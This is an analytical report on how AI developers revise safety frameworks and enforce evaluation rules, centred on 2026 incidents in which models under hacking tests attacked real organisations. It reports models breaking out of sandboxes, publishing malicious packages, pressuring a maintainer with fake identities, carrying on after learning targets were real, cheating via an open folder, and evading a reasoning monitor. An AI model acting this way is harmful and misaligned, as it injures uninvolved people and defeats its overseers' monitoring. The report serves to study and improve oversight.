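A company can also change what it promised to do about a test result without changing the test. Anthropic did this in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A result that would have required a pause in January might therefore not require one in March, even with the same score.

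Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. The main objection is that a pledge to pause is most useful when competitors are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to carry on. Anthropic may be right about the effect of stopping alone, but it already had competitors when it made the pledge, so outsiders have reason to put less weight on its next one.

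The policy has changed again since then. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes since the previous report, including updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It also lists changes to redactions, governance, review and the dates that reports cover. That month, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold for AI research.

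This is close to the situation METR warned about, because Anthropic revised a threshold and then judged its own models against it. The revision does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the report lists the changes near the front, where they are easy to find. A company in this position can address the suspicion by publishing its judgement under both the old and new thresholds.

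Estimates soon moved closer to the threshold for AI research. thezvi notes that Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, about six weeks before METR published its higher estimate. Anthropic has since activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written summary of a Financial Times story. If that is right, the revised policy still has some force. Techkoll also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, have criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Activating part of the policy doesn't answer that criticism, which is about whether Anthropic should pursue this goal at all.

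Anthropic is more open about changes to its safety roadmap, a list of goals that accompanies the policy. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps former goals in their original wording, with the date each was set, the target date and the outcome. One goal from February 2026 concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October and took it off the roadmap on 19 October.

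According to the entry, Anthropic compared its automated system with bug bounties on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September. That may be a fair test of the method, but the goal also covered chemical weapons. Readers can see this and ask about chemical weapons because the original wording is still on the page.

Anthropic plans to publish another addition, a framework on the pace of AI development, by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It would treat the speed of research separately from the safeguards on any one model.

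OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a similar escape clause. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promises to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI planned to revise the framework. OpenAI was still using the framework's categories in September, when it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

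### A change log for the invented test

After seeing the results, the invented company's team decides that the runs in which the model cheated should not count as failures, because the company itself had left the folder open. The team records the decision in a log.

| Version | Change and reason | Approver | Had anyone seen results? | Old runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 4 May | First registered version, which counts cheating as failure | Test owner | No | None yet | 56.5% (52 of 92) |
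| 1.0.1, 21 May | Clarification: "cheating" includes copying the file from anywhere except the target server, because a reviewer had asked | Test owner | Yes | Checked, and none changed | 56.5% (52 of 92) |
| 1.1, 24 May | Amendment: cheating runs no longer count, because a harness error made them possible | Test owner and an outside reviewer | Yes | All 100 rescored, none repeated | 63.4% (52 of 82) |
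| 2.0, 8 June | New protocol: closed folder, 60 new tasks and a limit on replacement runs | Test owner and an outside reviewer | Yes for version 1, no for version 2 | Kept under version 1 | None yet |

The company publishes the scores under both 1.0 and 1.1, so that readers can see which of its claims depend on the change.

| Claim | Under 1.0 | Under 1.1 | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can break into servers like these | 52 successes | 52 successes | Yes |
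| It broke in during more than half of the runs that counted | 56.5% | 63.4% | Yes |
| Its measured score is under 60% | 56.5% | 63.4% | No |
| The company may call it "below the line" | No | No | The data never supported it |
| Its true success rate is above 60% | Not shown | Not shown | The data never supported it |

Even the simplest interval for the new score, which treats every run as independent, is about 53% to 74%. It includes the 60% threshold, so the data don't show whether the model is above or below it. The company still has to add the stronger safeguards under version 1.1, as it did under version 1.0.

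This amendment raised the score on a test of dangerous ability. A higher score is against the company's interest, so readers have little reason to suspect the change. They should be more suspicious of a change that lowered the score. Suppose the original protocol had counted cheating as success, for a score of 67.4%. After seeing that result, the team could argue that copying a file from an open folder isn't hacking, count those runs as failures and report 56.5%. The argument is reasonable, and the team might sincerely believe it. If the company's decision depended only on whether the score was under 60%, this change would have removed the need for stronger safeguards. The company's actual rule would still require them, because the whole interval has to be under 60%.

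A protocol can let a change made after the results add safeguards immediately, but make a change that would remove them wait for new runs under the new rule. For the invented company, those runs will come from version 2.0. It can't add its 52 earlier successes to the new total, because they came from different tasks and a harness with an open folder.

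## How are the rules enforced, and how have they failed?

A rule about evaluations does little good if nobody notices when a person, program or model breaks it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that models had attacked real organisations during hacking tests. All three had rules and checks, but these failed in different ways.

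### Why did Anthropic take months to notice?

Anthropic uses outside firms to build some of its hacking tests. In tests from one firm, Irregular, Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither company knew the models had access, and Anthropic accepts that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped to reveal the mistake.

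In six runs, the models attacked real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target in four runs, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so it was available. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The first attack was in April. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

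On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching the transcripts of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found all three incidents, after holding the evidence for up to three months.

Its usual practice of reviewing a sample of transcripts was unlikely to catch the attacks. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have had to read about 55,000. They would also have had to recognise the attacks, which Irregular says often came hundreds of steps into a run, in logs that are full of hacking by design.

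This explains why the attacks were hard to find in the transcripts, but not why nobody noticed the open connection. A short program trying to reach a public website from inside the sandbox could have revealed it before the first run. Network logs are also easier to check than transcripts, because any connection to an outside address is a fault in a test that should be offline. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected those logs, who was responsible for reading them, and whether anyone had seen unusual traffic before 23 July. In a second letter on 2 September, he complained that Anthropic had not answered.

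### What did the stored transcripts make possible?

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could identify the victims and tell them what its models had done. It could also correct its account, which was wrong about the number of incidents and their cause.

Casar had also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were only three incidents. A week after his second letter, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January 2026. The July search had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they had missed some. Nobody noticed the incident for about seven months, until staff found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR to review. In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its target out of reach and tried eight times to quit the task, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent,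 details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It could not quit, and went on to break into an outside organisation's machine.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Human review would have been impractical, since at one minute per transcript it would take one person about 77 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude can make mistakes when reviewing transcripts, so it does not prove that there were no other serious incidents.

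Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. It inferred that belief mostly from what the models had written in their reasoning. Researchers later restarted the saved runs from chosen points and changed the evidence the model saw. Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behaviour when it was made clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

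The research model stopped its attack in the original run after identifying its target as real, which Anthropic cited in July as one reason for "cautious optimism". When researchers restarted the run, the model usually kept attacking, so the original stop may have been luck. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models as well as the faulty set-up, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

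METR agreed to investigate all four incidents. Its initial agreement, which Anthropic announced on 9 September, runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the attacks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by mid-November. The Indian Express notes that METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research came from a separate project.

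### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the test in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one. Irregular usually checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but this time its staff missed a little-known web domain. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and also cited time pressure.

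Several competing developers used Irregular, so its mistakes affected more than one of them. EconoTimes reports that Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website. A Meta model changed a real website's database during a test in early July, and Google confirmed that a Gemini model had reached systems at three companies in May.

Irregular argues that these were "not materially separate incidents" because the problem came from a single test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, which supports Woodward's view. The number of incidents also matters to the organisations the models attacked,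 whatever the cause.

Woodward also noticed that Irregular gives three explanations for the clash of names: human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the test is built. He argues that Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run would help only with the last. That seems slightly too strict, because a second check might also catch a name that the first one missed. His broader complaint, that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", is harder to answer. Irregular gives no total number of incidents, no dates, no named people responsible for the fixes and no way to check whether they work.

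Irregular wrote in its post that it made sure the affected outsiders were told, so The Record's criticism that Irregular had not said whether anyone told them also looks mistaken. Irregular has disabled the faulty test and is setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security. It plans to agree the details of each set-up with its customers in writing and to publish a white paper on safer testing, though it has given no date.

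### How were OpenAI's and AISI's cases different?

OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an environment that should have been sealed. OpenAI therefore had a better excuse than Anthropic for the escape itself, but it also had more warning.

OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By 4 July the agents had caused an outage on an internal server. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, and the hacking tests resumed. The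 attack on Hugging Face followed about a week later. Agents also got into other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

OpenAI's monitoring had worked, but people treated each warning as a separate technical fault. Casar notes that OpenAI admitted nobody escalated the May observation. The plan in OpenAI's technical report includes stronger isolation, more monitoring of models' reasoning and a central process for handling incidents, which addresses the failure most directly. A protocol could go further and require the whole test to stop after any unexpected internet access, and to restart only if someone outside the testing team approves.

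According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. Some of the models' safety filters were off. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Cyber Daily reports that AISI began investigating within an hour of discovering the activity on 28 July. It ended the tests and published its account a week later.

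The legal news service Out-Law reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The main fault was therefore in the protocol, and AISI's staff responded well once they saw the result. Bad runs were also easier for them to find than for Anthropic's staff. Ten of the 122 runs were bad, so a random sample of 20 transcripts had about an 85% chance of including at least one.

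| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Closed, but models broke out | Open on purpose |
| What was missing | A check that the connection was closed | A duty to stop and escalate | Clear limits on what agents could do online |
| First known sign | An attack in January, which nobody noticed | A staff observation in late May | Unusual activity on 28 July |
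| What led to a full investigation | OpenAI's disclosure in July | The attack on Hugging Face | AISI's own discovery |

AISI and Anthropic published follow-up work on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed. When Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Clearer instructions would probably not have been enough, because AISI found that the model often continued even after learning that its targets were real people unconnected to the test.

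### What can each kind of check detect?

The table below is a synthesis of these cases and does not describe any one organisation's system.

| Means of enforcement | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | Breaches that software can recognise, such as a changed file or an outside connection | Behaviour its designers did not expect |
| Sign-off | Missing steps and missing evidence | A false statement that everyone believes |
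| Deviation log | Departures that somebody noticed and admitted | Departures that nobody noticed, or that someone hid |
| Internal audit | Checks that no one is carrying out | Problems that senior managers do not want to find |
| Outside audit | Errors that insiders overlook or have reason to excuse | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Contract | Earlier tests that used a set-up later found to be faulty | Faults that left no record |

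Of these measures, only automatic blocks can reliably stop a run before it does damage. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test or to use an unexpected internet connection. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the saved incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads models' reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. These tests were also fairly easy, since the monitors' designers already knew about the attacks.

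During training, a block may teach a model to avoid the monitor instead of the forbidden behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the version it uses in training so as not to encourage this.

Sign-off is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. If a form lists "no internet access" and both the tester and the approver simply believe it, the approver's signature adds no assurance. The approver should ask for the log of a failed connection attempt made from the same sandbox shortly before the test.

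People can also overrule a check that was right. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person decided how to handle each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some valid flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated them only after repairs. It is now making flags harder to dismiss. A second reviewer could also recheck a random sample of dismissed flags to measure how often the first reviewer was wrong.

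### What is a deviation log good for?

A deviation log lists each departure from the protocol. An entry should give the date, the rule broken, what happened, who found it, whether anyone had seen results, and which runs it affected. The log stops people who notice a breach from quietly deciding that it was unimportant, but it can't reveal a breach that nobody noticed.

In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, a small academic study, the independent researcher Marincat (2026) trained 60 systems, each made up of four linked modules, to carry out sequences of arithmetic operations. The study tested whether a system learns better when each module can read only its own part of the problem. Under the preregistered plan, nobody would evaluate any system until all 60 had finished training. But the software evaluated each system as it finished, so some results existed before all the training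 had ended.

The study discloses this, along with a correction that Marincat made after the results were known. The plan had given the number of cases in one diagnostic test as 1,224 instead of 2,448. Readers can check the correction against the design, which calls for 12 operations in each of three positions, with 17 starting values and four phrasings (12 × 3 × 17 × 4 = 2,448). Some records of the checks before training and of duplicate audits are also missing.

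The broken embargo probably did not create the main result. Restricting what the modules could read improved accuracy in all 12 matched comparisons, and the smallest gain was 39 percentage points, compared with the 20 the plan required. Marincat reports that the scientific protocol was not changed in response to the early results. Readers have to take that partly on trust because the disclosure cannot replace the missing records. Without the disclosure, though, they would have known only that a preregistered study had passed its main test.

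### Who audits the testers?

Internal auditors check whether other teams follow the rules. They should report to the board, or at least to someone who does not run the tests or manage the launch. It is often most useful for them to ask, as Casar did, who was supposed to be reading the logs. They can also run drills, such as opening a harmless connection in a supposedly sealed test and timing how long it takes anyone to notice. A drill like this at Anthropic in the spring might have exposed the problem without harming anyone. But internal auditors work for the company, and its managers can limit their time or ignore their findings.

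Outside auditors are freer to criticise, but what they can find depends on what they are allowed to see. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers with this level of access can find weak arguments, but not transcripts that the company has overlooked. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

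When researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Their 91-page report examines how the agents worked together. The warnings that staff missed in May and June fell outside that period, and the public learned about them from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing them, but an outside audit of enforcement has to cover the weeks before an incident, when someone could still have prevented it.

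METR's agreement with Anthropic avoids that limit by covering transcripts from outside the period of the attacks. Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing for the audit. METR has also gained wider access at Anthropic as an embedded evaluator, under separate terms.

### Should clients have a right to learn about faults later?

Contracts for testing usually cover a single piece of work. A commentary in SC Media argues that they should also cover the equipment used for it, because a fault found during one customer's test may have affected other customers' tests. If an evaluator discovers three months after a test that a harness was misconfigured, a customer needs to know whether its runs used that harness.

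The commentary proposes that the evaluator keep a dated record of every run. It would list the harness version, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, and the location of the stored evidence. The evaluator would have to tell every affected client about a serious fault, no matter whose test revealed it. Clients could also ask the evaluator to check their past runs against the faulty set-up.

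The Irregular case shows why this would help. Anthropic told Irregular about the attacks on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a similar one two days later. Large developers may get such a warning quickly because they work closely with their evaluators and are important customers. A smaller client might never be told. The duty could be limited to serious faults in equipment that the client's runs used, and the evaluator would not have to reveal anything about other customers.

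This right to ask would also improve the evidence, because an open connection can let a model look up answers. A client that learns about one may need to withdraw a score as well as look for victims. But the right is useless if the evaluator has already deleted its logs, so the contract must also set how long the evaluator keeps them.

The organisations that the models attacked never agreed to take part, so contracts do not help them. They have to rely on the law or on the developer's willingness to tell them about the attack.

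### Which duties are law, and which are promises?

Most of the rules in company frameworks and testing protocols are promises that managers can change, and outsiders usually have no remedy except publicity. The accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by imposing fines. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Until then, whether a developer allows an outside audit will often depend on what it has promised and what its customers demand.

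Europe's legally binding reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Casar describes an internal research model at the centre of the incident. The rules probably miss such models because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mainly apply to those that a company puts on the European market. The gap is awkward because hacking tests often use unreleased models with fewer safeguards than the public versions.

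Ordinary laws against computer misuse may also apply. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim filed a criminal complaint. Whether they must do so depends on the country, and it is unclear whether any authority has opened an investigation. The Record reports that neither Irregular nor its customers have said publicly whether they notified regulators.

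Voluntary disclosure has been uneven. Anthropic published its first three incidents within a week of finding them, and AISI was as quick with its own. Anthropic's fourth incident became public only on 9 September, although staff had found the missing transcripts in August. Reuters found that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Political pressure has limits too. Casar asked Anthropic for its logs by letter and did not get them, and a single member of Congress can't compel a company to hand them over.

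### Are the checks worth what they cost?

Enforcement takes time away from other work. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Even before then, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most work on new product features had stopped. Pausing tests also has a safety downside, because the developer learns less about what its new model can do.

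Extra rules can also make people less careful if following them becomes paperwork. A tester with 48 hours to finish thousands of runs may tick a box marked "sandbox sealed" without checking. The ticked box then gives everyone else a reason not to check. The prompts in Anthropic's tests similarly presented as fact something nobody had verified.

Undetected errors also cause harm and extra work. The faulty Irregular tests led to attacks on several outside organisations, and more runs took place with the same fault while nobody noticed. The developers then had to search their records, tell the victims and reconsider what they had said about their models. Anthropic's search covered hundreds of millions of transcripts.

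Organisations should probably insist first on the checks that take the least effort. For example, a script can quickly test whether a sandbox can reach the internet and block the run if it can. Reading transcripts takes far more work, and an outside audit takes more still. An outside audit is most valuable when an evaluation result will decide whether a company releases a model, or when the company has already missed something serious. For every check, the protocol should require evidence that a reviewer can inspect months later, such as the log of the failed connection, because a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a ticked box.
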